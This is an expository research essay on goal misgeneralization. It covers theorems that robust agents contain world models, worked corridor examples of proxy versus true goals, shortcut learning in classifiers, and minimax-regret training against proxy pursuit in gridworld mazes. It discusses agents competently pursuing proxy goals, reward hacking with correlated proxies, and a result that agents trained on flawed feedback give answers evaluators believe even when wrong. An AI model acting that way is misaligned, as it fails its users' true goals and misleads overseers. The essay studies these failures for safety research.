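Many trained agents, such as reactive policies that map observations straight to actions, have no labelled transition model to inspect. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if an agent does well under enough different shifts, its behaviour nevertheless encodes a model of its environment.

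In this setting, the agent observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a utility, which plays the role of reward. A shift is an outside change to the environment's variables, such as fixing one of them at a certain value. The agent is assumed to know which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that had to discover the shift for itself would need at least the same knowledge. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effects of such shifts.

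Theorem 1 of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" concerns an agent that decides optimally under every such shift and every random mixture of shifts. For almost all decision tasks in which the best policy depends on the environment, the agent's decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the utility. Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. If their regret never exceeds δ, their decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links and whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, Theorem 3 shows that a causal model is enough to work out optimal policies under any of these shifts, for any utility function that depends on the modelled variables. An approximate model gives policies whose regret grows in proportion to the model's error.

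The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose a machine places a coin at one end of the corridor, and the agent earns 1 for betting on the correct end. When a lamp is red, the machine chooses the left end with probability 0.7. The observer doesn't know this number, but can tell the agent that with probability q the lamp will be red and the machine will place the coin, and that otherwise someone will put the coin at the right end. The coin is then on the left with probability 0.7q. An optimal agent bets left when this is more than 0.5, so it switches at q = 5/7, and the observer can calculate the unknown number as 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7. If the same procedure with a green lamp gives a different number, the lamp influences the coin. The figures come from a worked example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

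This calculation works only because the observer knows the agent's utility function, which Richens and Everitt assume throughout. If a correct bet on the right end were worth 1.25 to the agent instead of 1, the agent would switch at about q = 0.79. An observer who wrongly assumed equal stakes would infer a probability of 0.63, and so would be mistaken about what the agent knows as well as about its goal.

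Richens and Everitt also exclude tasks in which the agent's decision changes the parts of the environment that affect its utility. Their result therefore covers betting on the coin but not walking to it, because each step changes where the agent is. They expected the result to extend to such tasks, and Ceriscioli and Mohan have since proved that it does in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), which also applies the method to sequential decisions. The algorithm in their earlier paper still requires a fully specified utility function.

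### Competence at long tasks requires a transition model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act over many steps and take goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The environment must be finite and fully visible to the agent, and every state must be reachable from every other.

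Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability p, and the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose the floor is slippery and a step to the right from cell 3 succeeds with an unknown probability p. The observer asks the agent to choose between two goals with its first move, pressing left to aim for at most k successes in a fixed number of tries or right to aim for more than k. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. As the observer raises k, the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is close to the expected number of successes, so the observer can estimate p from the value of k at the switch. If p is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error in this estimate is guaranteed to be at most 0.19 for goals of depth 11 and 0.06 for goals of depth 101.

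Richens and colleagues proved that an agent pursuing only the outcome of its next step can be optimal even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. Knowledge of the environment becomes necessary when tasks are long.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered deeper goals. Later proofs also relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that low average regret across the test goals is enough,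 even if the agent does badly on some of them.

These theorems show that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A reactive policy could satisfy their conditions without searching through options.

### Why the theorems leave the goal open

An agent that copes with many shifts or long tasks must have learned a good deal about how its environment works, whatever its architecture, and not just a few habits that happened to work in training. All these theorems show what an agent must know if it is already competent. But they don't predict that an agent trained on a few levels will stay competent elsewhere. For example, the medical AI that Bellot and colleagues describe is fully competent in training but could have the wrong causal model for its new patients.

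Skill at many goals in one environment doesn't guarantee skill in a changed one. Richens and colleagues describe two variables that change together. An agent can achieve every goal in the original environment by predicting how the pair will change, without knowing which variable influences the other. It may need that knowledge once an outside change affects one of them. Nayebi argues more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

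The theorems take the goal as given. If the utility function is the true goal, low regret under every shift rules out competent proxy pursuit, because a proxy pursuer would have high regret in a distinguishing level. If the utility function is the proxy, the theorems apply to an agent that pursues the proxy competently. The planner that walks to the coin and the planner that walks to cell 6 can have the same transition model. By Theorem 3 of Richens and Everitt, a causal model is as useful for one goal as for another, which generalizes the argument about planners with biased reward models.

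Richens and colleagues describe three elements, the environment's dynamics, the goal and the policy, and methods that infer one from the other two. Planning derives a policy from the dynamics and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the dynamics and the policy, which is the agent's behaviour. Their own method infers the dynamics from the policy and the goal. An observer with only the policy is like someone who watches the corridor agent walk right without knowing what it pursues or what it believes the buttons do.

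*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2024 theorem takes the utility function as given, whereas a trained agent may have internalized a proxy. The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Its Lemma 1 assumes that the environment is ambiguous in this way, that the two goals diverge sharply elsewhere, and that training may produce any agent that is fully competent on the training distributions. Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal after a shift. The lemma gives no probability for this outcome, which depends on which of the competent agents the training method tends to produce.

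## What do linear models predict when goal and proxy separate?

During training, the coin is always at the right end of the corridor, so the rewards fit the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the right end equally well. Once the coin moves, the agent's behavior depends on how its learned rule divides the credit between the two. Linear models make this division explicit. They describe a situation by a few features, multiply each by a weight and add up the results.

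Two linear agents with the same training can divide credit between goal and proxy in the same way, yet one walks purposefully in the test while the other dithers. The corridor calculations below are worked examples, not published results.

### A planner with two weights

Take a planner with a perfect transition model and a reward model with two features, "at coin" and "at right end". Each feature is 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise:

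$$\hat R = w_c\,[\text{at coin}] + w_r\,[\text{at right end}].$$

In training, both features are 1 in cell 6 and 0 everywhere else. The reward in cell 6 is 1, so training determines only that $w_c+w_r=1$. In the test, the predicted reward is $w_c$ at the left end, where the coin is, and $w_r$ at the right end. The planner compares $w_c\,0.9^{d_c}$ with $w_r\,0.9^{d_r}$, where $d_c$ and $d_r$ are the numbers of steps to the coin and to the right end.

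With equal weights, the planner goes to the nearer end. From cell 3, which is equally far from both ends, it may go either way, but its first step leaves it two steps nearer to one end than the other, so it never turns back. With weights of 0.3 on the coin and 0.7 on the right end, it chooses the coin only if $0.9^{\,d_r-d_c}<3/7$, so the coin must be at least 9 steps nearer than the right end. The largest difference in this corridor is 4 steps, from cell 1, so the planner walks to the right end from every cell. In a much longer corridor, it would walk to the coin from some cells and to the right end from others. A single goal with two parts explains both walks, though an observer might think the planner was inconsistent.

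However the credit is divided, this planner never paces back and forth indefinitely. The weights sum to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. From cell 3, walking to one of the ends therefore always has an expected return of at least 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405, while pacing forever has a return of 0.

### A reactive policy with two weights

A reactive policy doesn't compare destinations. Suppose it computes a score for stepping right rather than left,

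$$s = a\,c + b,\qquad P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where c is +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The constant b is a preference for stepping right whatever the agent sees. In training c is always +1, so training affects only the sum a + b. Say that this sum has reached 4, at which point the agent steps right 98% of the time. In the test c is −1, and the score becomes b − a.

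| Coin weight a | Constant b | Chance that a step goes right | Chance of finishing at the right end | Return, true goal | Return, proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1.75 | 2.25 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.9975 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

When the split is 2 and 2, the two parts cancel and the agent walks at random. If an unfamiliar input removed the coin signal instead of reversing it, only the constant would remain and the same agent would walk right. When the split is 1 and 3, the agent pursues the proxy almost as well as the planner does.

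A small bias in each step compounds over the walk. Every route from cell 3 to the right end has a mirror image that leads to the left end. The route to the right end contains three more steps right than left, so it is $(e^{s})^3$ times as likely as its mirror image. The odds of finishing on the right are therefore the cube of the odds of stepping right. With a score of 2, the odds are 7.4 to 1 for each step and 403 to 1 for the whole walk. With a score of 0.5, they are 1.6 to 1 for each step and 4.5 to 1 for the whole walk, which would rise to 148 to 1 if each end were ten steps away instead of three.

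Longer training also makes the policy more coherent in the test, even if the division of credit doesn't change. A higher score always earns slightly more in training, so the sum keeps growing. If the constant's share stays at 55%, the chance of finishing at the right end rises from 0.77 when the sum is 4 to 0.92 when it is 8.

### What divides the credit?

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. If two features are equal in every training example and their weights start at zero, the weights change identically and stay equal. For least-squares fitting, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general result that gradient descent started at zero converges to the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

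In the corridor, this rule gives the planner weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and the reactive policy a split of 2 and 2. The planner walks straight to one end and the reactive policy wanders, even though their training and division of credit are the same.

The rule also depends on units. If a sensor registers the right end as 3 instead of 1, the smallest-norm solution has a weight of 0.1 on the coin and 0.3 on the right end. The proxy then supplies 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of the predicted reward, and the planner would walk away from a coin unless it was at least 21 steps nearer than the right end. In the reactive policy, raising the constant input from 1 to about 1.7 is enough to produce the split of 1 and 3.

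### A planner that takes its reward literally

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied a planner whose linear reward function had to score terrain that its designer never considered. The mistake comes from the designer rather than from learning, but as with the planner in the corridor, the training environment leaves part of the reward undetermined.

The Lavaland gridworld contains a target, dirt, grass and lava. The robot should reach the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The designer considers only a training map of 70% dirt and 30% grass and chooses a proxy reward that works well there. The test maps are 5% lava.

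In the simplest version, the robot has an indicator for each type of terrain, but nothing in training constrains the weight on lava. In another version, two sensors agree throughout training, but in the test one registers lava as the target and the other registers it as grass. The harder versions have no lava indicator. Each cell instead produces 50 noisy numbers, and the designer wants to reward the target with +1, dirt with +0.1 and grass with −0.2. The designer either fits a linear function to 1,000 examples of the known terrains or trains a classifier to recognize those terrains and uses its output as the reward, and both methods give lava an arbitrary score.

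A planner that takes the proxy literally drives straight through lava when the proxy doesn't penalize it. The alternative that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treats the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants. If $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count that the proxy produces in training, the probability of a candidate set of true weights w is

$$P(w\mid\text{proxy})\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

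where β expresses trust in the designer and Z(w) adjusts for how well other proxies would have done. Lava never occurs in training, so its weight doesn't affect the fraction and stays as uncertain as it was before. The robot then draws several sets of weights from this distribution and plans for the worst of them.

The experimenters measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The cautious robot entered it less often than the literal planner, even without a lava indicator. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier, because a classifier that has never seen lava can easily label some of it as the target.

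Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. In the corridor, if each weight could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case for either end would be a reward of 0, so the cautious planner would have no reason to leave cell 3. Its score would make it look incoherent, although it would be reasoning correctly about an ambiguous goal.

The planners in Lavaland know how the robot moves on the test maps, so the error bound for an inaccurate transition model isn't relevant. The experiments show where a competent planner goes when its reward is partly arbitrary, but they don't test whether planners stay competent.

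### Why learners use proxies they don't need

Adding a few levels in which the coin is elsewhere may not be enough to fix the problem in the corridor, and research on classifiers shows why. There, a feature that predicts the correct label in training but not after the shift is called spurious, or a shortcut, and it corresponds to the proxy.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why classifiers rely on spurious features even when the true feature determines the label perfectly. Its standard example is a classifier trained to distinguish cows from camels on images where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The paper considers linear classifiers. On separable data, gradient descent would bring these to the max-margin classifier if it ran forever. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights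 that put every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary with a margin of at least 1.

They found that the proxy can get in through the geometry of the data. Fitting more examples with the true features alone takes larger weights, probably because larger datasets contain more hard cases. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the background for the majority of the examples and the animal's shape for the few that the background gets wrong. If $r$ is the norm needed to fit only this minority, divided by the norm needed to fit everything, then the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on a spurious feature with values ±1 satisfies

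$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\;w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1.$$

When r is 0.01, the proxy's weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the background then lowers an animal's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any animal whose margin was 1.

A linear classifier can also rely on the proxy because training stops early. Suppose the true feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the proxy agrees with it in 90% of examples. The max-margin classifier gives the proxy zero weight. But the first step of gradient descent adds 0.8 to the proxy's weight for every 1 it adds to the true feature's weight, because 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. As the examples become well classified, the gradients shrink and the correction slows down. Under the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the proxy's weight settles near ½ ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.1, while the true feature's weight grows with the logarithm of training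 time. Halving the ratio of the proxy's weight to the true feature's weight therefore requires a total training time of roughly the square of the time already spent. The true feature's weight is still larger, so in this example the classifier makes mistakes only if the shift also increases the proxy's magnitude.

To isolate this second effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which the proxy was right half the time, then duplicated the examples where it was right until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained with the duplicates relied more on the proxy.

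### Which part of training is to blame?

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a much stronger failure in a linear model. One input equaled the label. Another was a proxy that was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time in training. The other 298 inputs were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On test data where the proxy agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy was below 40%.

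The model used the large proxy for most training examples and memorized the noise in the others. For a max-margin classifier, this takes smaller weights than using the reliable input. In the test, its accuracy was about 90% where the proxy was right and about 30% where it was wrong. A model that favored neither input would have scored 50% in the second group, so this one mostly followed the proxy.

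Puli and colleagues blame the preference for large margins. They proved that with more examples than inputs, a linear classifier that gives every example the same margin must rely only on the reliable input, and they designed loss functions that push training towards equal margins. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, by Bombari and Mondelli (2025), proves that least-squares regression with enough data and no penalty on large weights learns, on average, not to rely on the proxy. This fits Puli and colleagues' explanation, because least squares penalizes overshooting a label as much as undershooting it and so doesn't favor large margins.

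A penalty on large weights makes the model use the proxy again. Suppose the label equals the true feature, the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and we add 0.1 times the sum of squared weights to the average squared error. The best weights are 0.725 for the true feature and 0.225 for the proxy. As the correlation approaches 1, the two weights become equal, as in the corridor. Bombari and Mondelli also proved, for their setting, that the penalty giving the best accuracy on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance on the proxy is still increasing. A designer who tunes a model on data like the training data will therefore tend to make it rely on the proxy. They also showed that a simple kind of model with far more parameters than examples behaves as if it had such a penalty even when nobody adds one.

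Equal margins do not always prevent a model from relying on the shortcut. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, using data that form clusters, most of which share the shortcut. If the clusters point in unrelated directions, with centres at distance 1 from the origin and a spread of σ², a cluster containing a share π of the data gets a weight of π/(σ² + π). With σ² = 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets 0.32 and one with 2.5% gets 0.02. With σ² = 0.001, they get 0.998 and 0.96. A larger spread within the clusters therefore makes the majority dominate, and Lim and colleagues found that this can persist when training controls the margins. Puli and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply because, with this spread, no single input reproduces the label exactly.

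### When the proxy is simpler

So far the true feature has been as easy to use as the proxy, but in practice it is often harder. Recognizing a coin, for example, is harder than always stepping right. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of pictures so that a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either picture was enough to tell the classes apart, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But networks trained on the pairs relied entirely on the digits, and randomly replacing the vehicles did not change their output. In another test, networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored several complex ones that were always right.

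Later work suggests this result is less absolute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the joined pictures, focusing on the strongest components of the trained networks, and found that the networks generally do learn about the vehicles. A network can therefore learn something about the true feature even when its output depends on the proxy.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a two-layer network learns a proxy first and exponentially fast. The true label in their model depends on whether two inputs differ, which no linear rule can compute, while the proxy is a third input that usually equals the label. Once the proxy classifies most examples well, the remaining error is small and the true feature hardly grows. If exceptions to the proxy are rare enough,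 the network ends up wrong on almost all of them, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the true rule without a proxy present. LaBonte and Muthukumar also have preliminary evidence that when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the true rule too, while retaining the proxy.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains why the amount of data matters. It compares learning to compressing a file, where the total length is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose the true rule takes 1,000 bits more to state than a proxy that fails in 10% of cases. Correcting the proxy takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the true rule gives a shorter total after about 2,100 examples. In the corridor, the proxy never fails in training and needs no corrections, so the true rule never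 gives a shorter total, however long training lasts.

Feature size also matters more in networks than in linear models. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) found that enlarging a proxy hardly affected linear models but made networks with even one nonlinear layer favour it, sometimes over a more reliable feature. Size had a large effect on the corridor planner, which gave 0.9 of the credit to the larger feature, because the two features in the corridor never disagree and only their size determines the split. In Hermann and colleagues' data the features sometimes disagreed, so the linear models had evidence about how reliable each one was.

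### Which assumptions make the agent coherent?

Feature sizes, penalties and the number of exceptions all affect the planner through its reward weights, which determine only its destination. To act coherently, the planner needs an accurate transition model and must take the best action every time. Suppose the planner with weights 0.3 and 0.7 instead chose its actions at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their expected returns. In cell 3, the expected return is 0.57 for stepping right and 0.46 for stepping left and then turning back, so it would step right only 53% of the time.

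Discounting also matters if the weights are equal. Without it, both ends would be worth the same from every cell, so a planner that broke ties at random would move exactly like the random walker instead of committing to one end.

In the reactive policy, the division of credit between the coin signal and the constant affects both where the agent goes and how coherently it moves, because the two can cancel. Always taking the higher-scoring action would remove nearly all the dithering. The agent would then walk straight to the right end if the constant were even slightly larger than the coin weight, and straight to the coin if it were slightly smaller.

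The classifier results can be read in the same way, since a policy that chooses between left and right is a classifier used at every step. If it followed the proxy in 70% of cases where proxy and goal disagreed, as Puli and colleagues' model did, and its errors were independent from step to step, it would finish at the proxy's end of the corridor with probability 0.93. If its errors instead came from irrelevant details that stayed the same throughout a level, it would walk straight to the proxy in 70% of levels and straight to the coin in the rest.

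## Does high training reward predict proxy pursuit or only allow it?

The linear models predict an agent's behaviour from details such as feature sizes and penalties on large weights. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the much weaker assumption that training finds some policy with a nearly perfect training return. Their first theorem shows that such a policy may competently pursue a proxy after a distribution shift, but the same proof also works for a policy that behaves incoherently.

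### A shift that separates the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level C-distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy has regret above C on the true goal. The corridor with the coin on the left is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.81. A level is non-distinguishing if every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the true goal.

In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The definition excludes levels where pursuing the proxy loses some true reward, but never more than C. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because training then rarely penalizes the proxy and deployment nearly always does. In the original corridor, α was 0 and β was 1.

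### A proxy pursuer can earn almost the full training reward

Real training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the theorem allows for any policy whose expected return on the training levels is within ε of the best achievable. Rewards are scaled so that every return lies between 0 and 1.

Theorem 1 states that if α is at most ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but its true return there is more than βC below the best possible.

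The proof constructs such a policy. In each distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C on the true goal, and the definition guarantees that there is one. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy. That costs nothing, because in a non-distinguishing level a proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the true goal. Since no policy can lose more than 1 in any level, the losses on the true goal are

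$$\text{training loss}\le(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot 1=\alpha\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{deployment loss}>(1-\beta)\cdot 0+\beta\cdot C=\beta C.$$

Suppose α and ε are both 0.01 in the corridor, and β is 1. The coin is then on the left in 1% of training levels and in every deployment level. An agent that always walks right earns 0.99 × 0.81 = 0.8019 in training. The best possible is 0.81, so the agent falls short by 0.0081, which is within the slack of 0.01. In deployment, the same agent earns nothing.

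### So can an agent that acts at random

The following argument is not in their paper, but it uses only the same arithmetic. The bound on the training loss requires only that the policy is optimal in non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 in the others, so it holds whatever the policy does in the distinguishing levels. A policy that acts at random there but is still optimal elsewhere also stays within ε of the best training return.

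The table compares four agents that all walk straight to the coin when it is on the right. They differ only in what they do when it is on the left.

| Behaviour when the coin is on the left | Training return | Training loss | Deployment return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks left to the coin | 0.8100 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Steps at random | 0.8045 | 0.0055 | 0.26 |
| Walks right to the empty end | 0.8019 | 0.0081 | 0 |
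| Paces back and forth forever | 0.8019 | 0.0081 | 0 |

All four agents are within 0.01 of the best training return, so Theorem 1's assumptions allow success, competent proxy pursuit and two kinds of incoherent failure. The proxy pursuer and the pacing agent have the same training return, and the random walker does slightly better than both. If better training reduced the slack from 0.01 to 0.007, it would rule out the proxy pursuer but not the random walker. This ordering depends on the corridor being small, because in a large maze a random walker would hardly ever find the coin and would lose almost as much as the proxy pursuer.

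The theorem allows so much because a policy may behave independently on each level, like a lookup table. What a real network learns on common levels also affects what it does on rare ones, and inductive bias determines how. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that "rather than modeling inductive bias, we characterize the *possibility* of goal misgeneralization."

Friedl and colleagues' lemma about ambiguous training environments has a similar limit. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to act optimally for some other goal after the shift, so it excludes incoherent failure. But an agent that performed perfectly in training and randomly afterwards would fit the same training data.

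*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that regret can't distinguish a merely suboptimal outcome from a harmful one, and proposes comparing the outcome with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. With no agent in the corridor, nobody collects the coin and the return is 0, so by this standard the proxy pursuer does no harm. The loss in Theorem 1 is reward the agent fails to collect, which may or may not involve damage.

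### Training against the worst case

The problem in Theorem 1 arises because rare levels hardly affect an average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied minimax expected regret as an alternative training objective. For each policy, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels that maximizes its expected regret. The goal of training is to find the policy for which this maximum is smallest.

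Theorem 2 states that if a policy's highest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its true return in deployment is within ε of the best, whatever the values of α and β. The proof is short. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them, and the smallest achievable maximum is 0. For any approximate solution π and any distribution of levels Λ, therefore,

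$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\max_{\Lambda'}G^R(\pi;\Lambda')\le 0+\varepsilon.$$

The deployment distribution is one possible Λ, so regret there is at most ε.

This proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so the theorem excludes incoherent failure as well as proxy pursuit. In the corridor, the adversary would always put the coin on the left, both for an agent that walks right and for one that steps at random when it sees the coin on the left. The first agent's regret would be 0.81 and the second's 0.55, both far above an ε of 0.01.

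Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that a policy that comes within ε of the best return under every distribution of levels must be an approximate minimax solution. Theorem 2 therefore nearly restates what it means to be robust to every shift, and the hard part is finding such a policy. With an imperfect adversary that always finds a regret within η of the true maximum, the guarantee weakens only from ε to ε + η.

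### What the guarantee assumes

The designers don't have to know the proxy goal or recognize distinguishing levels, but the adversary must be able to train the agent on those levels. If a level generator can only put coins on the right, the adversary can't discover that the agent ignores coins on the left.

The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. Suppose a faulty sensor rewards the agent for reaching the right end even when the coin is on the left. The agent that walks to the coin then has high regret under that reward, and training on the adversary's levels would teach it to stop. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that learn to answer questions from an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal for this feedback will give the answers the evaluator believes, including the wrong ones.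 *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, extending minimax regret to cases where the reward may be wrong, with the adversary choosing how strongly the proxy reward correlates with the true one.

Finally, the agent must be able to see which level it is in. Suppose some corridors are dark, so that it can't see the coin. Its best strategy against an adversary is to walk to an end chosen at random, for a regret of 0.405 wherever the coin is. No policy can bring the highest regret below that, so the objective doesn't reward the agent for doing better than 0.405 in lit corridors. An agent that sees the coin on the left and still walks right half the time would count as optimal. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes how learning stalls in this situation, because the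 adversary keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall any further, and proposes a refined objective to address the problem.

Maximizing worst-case return would not give the same protection as minimizing worst-case regret. If a wall seals off the coin in one level, every policy earns 0 there, so every policy has the same worst case. Regret in that level is also 0 for every policy, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese against an adversary that minimized return, in most runs about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. The agents performed badly even in the ordinary levels, so this attempt to prevent proxy pursuit produced incapable agents.

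### Three gridworlds

To see what trained agents do, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments in which a mouse moves through randomly generated 13-by-13 mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it is usually on a dish that can be anywhere. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns rewards for opening chests and uses up one key for each. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key helps. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

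The experimenters varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training drew its levels from the fixed training distribution. The table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary training produced agents that pursued the true goal.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
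| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10% |

For comparison, Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun.

The experimenters also tried two regret-based methods that store levels for further training. Robust prioritized level replay samples levels from the training distribution and keeps those where the agent's estimated regret is highest. The second method, ACCEL, does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variants of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

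Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimator takes the highest return the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts its latest average return there. An idealized estimator replaces the first number with the best possible return, which the experimenters calculated by solving each maze.

In most cases, both methods trained on distinguishing levels much more often than those levels occurred in the training distribution. In Cheese in the Corner, when 1% of levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the cheese, while ordinary training still failed. ACCEL with the idealized estimator was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

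Longer training also helped a little, which is consistent with Theorem 1 if longer training reduces ε. In Cheese on a Dish with an α of 0.001, agents trained the ordinary way gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With rarer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

One experiment shows that α and ε aren't enough to predict the failure. The mouse's view of the maze is a set of grids, called channels, that each mark the positions of one kind of object. In the main experiments, one channel marked the cheese and six identical channels marked the dish. With only one dish channel, every method was somewhat robust even at small values of α. Adding dish channels made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish. The extra channels don't change which policies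 have a high return, so they must affect which of those policies training finds. This may happen for the same reason as in the linear models, where gradient descent gives equal weights to features that always agree, so six copies of the dish would get six-sevenths of the total weight.

### Did the agents pursue the proxy?

To tell the two failures apart, the experimenters first confirmed that agents with low scores in distinguishing levels still performed well in ordinary ones. They then scored behaviour in the distinguishing levels on the proxy goal, which they had never used as a reward in training. Agents that did badly on the true goal tended to do well on the proxy, which indicates that they had kept their skills.

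This evidence is strongest in Cheese on a Dish. The generator places the cheese and the dish independently in distinguishing levels, so a mouse that wandered aimlessly would find each equally often. Aimless movement therefore can't explain a high score for the dish and a low score for the cheese. The evidence is weaker in Keys and Chests, where a precise proxy is hard to define. The experimenters measured how many keys the mouse carried on average, reasoning that a mouse with more than three had collected too many. But a mouse that wandered aimlessly would also pick up keys it didn't need.

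The scores are also averages over many levels, so they can hide a mix of outcomes. For Cheese in the Corner, the experimenters took one maze and moved the cheese to 122 different positions. Some agents reached the cheese in most of them but failed in others. The maps of these results show only the return on the true goal, not whether the mouse went to the corner or got lost when it failed.

### Where regret-based training failed

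Theorem 2 holds for any α, but the regret-based methods did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. Prioritized level replay can't store a level it has never sampled, and ACCEL in its main form could only edit distinguishing levels it had already found. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese anywhere or change the number of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented proxy pursuit even with an α of 0. The failures in the main experiments were therefore partly due to restrictions on the adversary.

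The other cause was the practical estimator. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimator did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the mouse is unlikely to get a high return by chance. The estimator then underestimates the best possible return, and therefore the regret.

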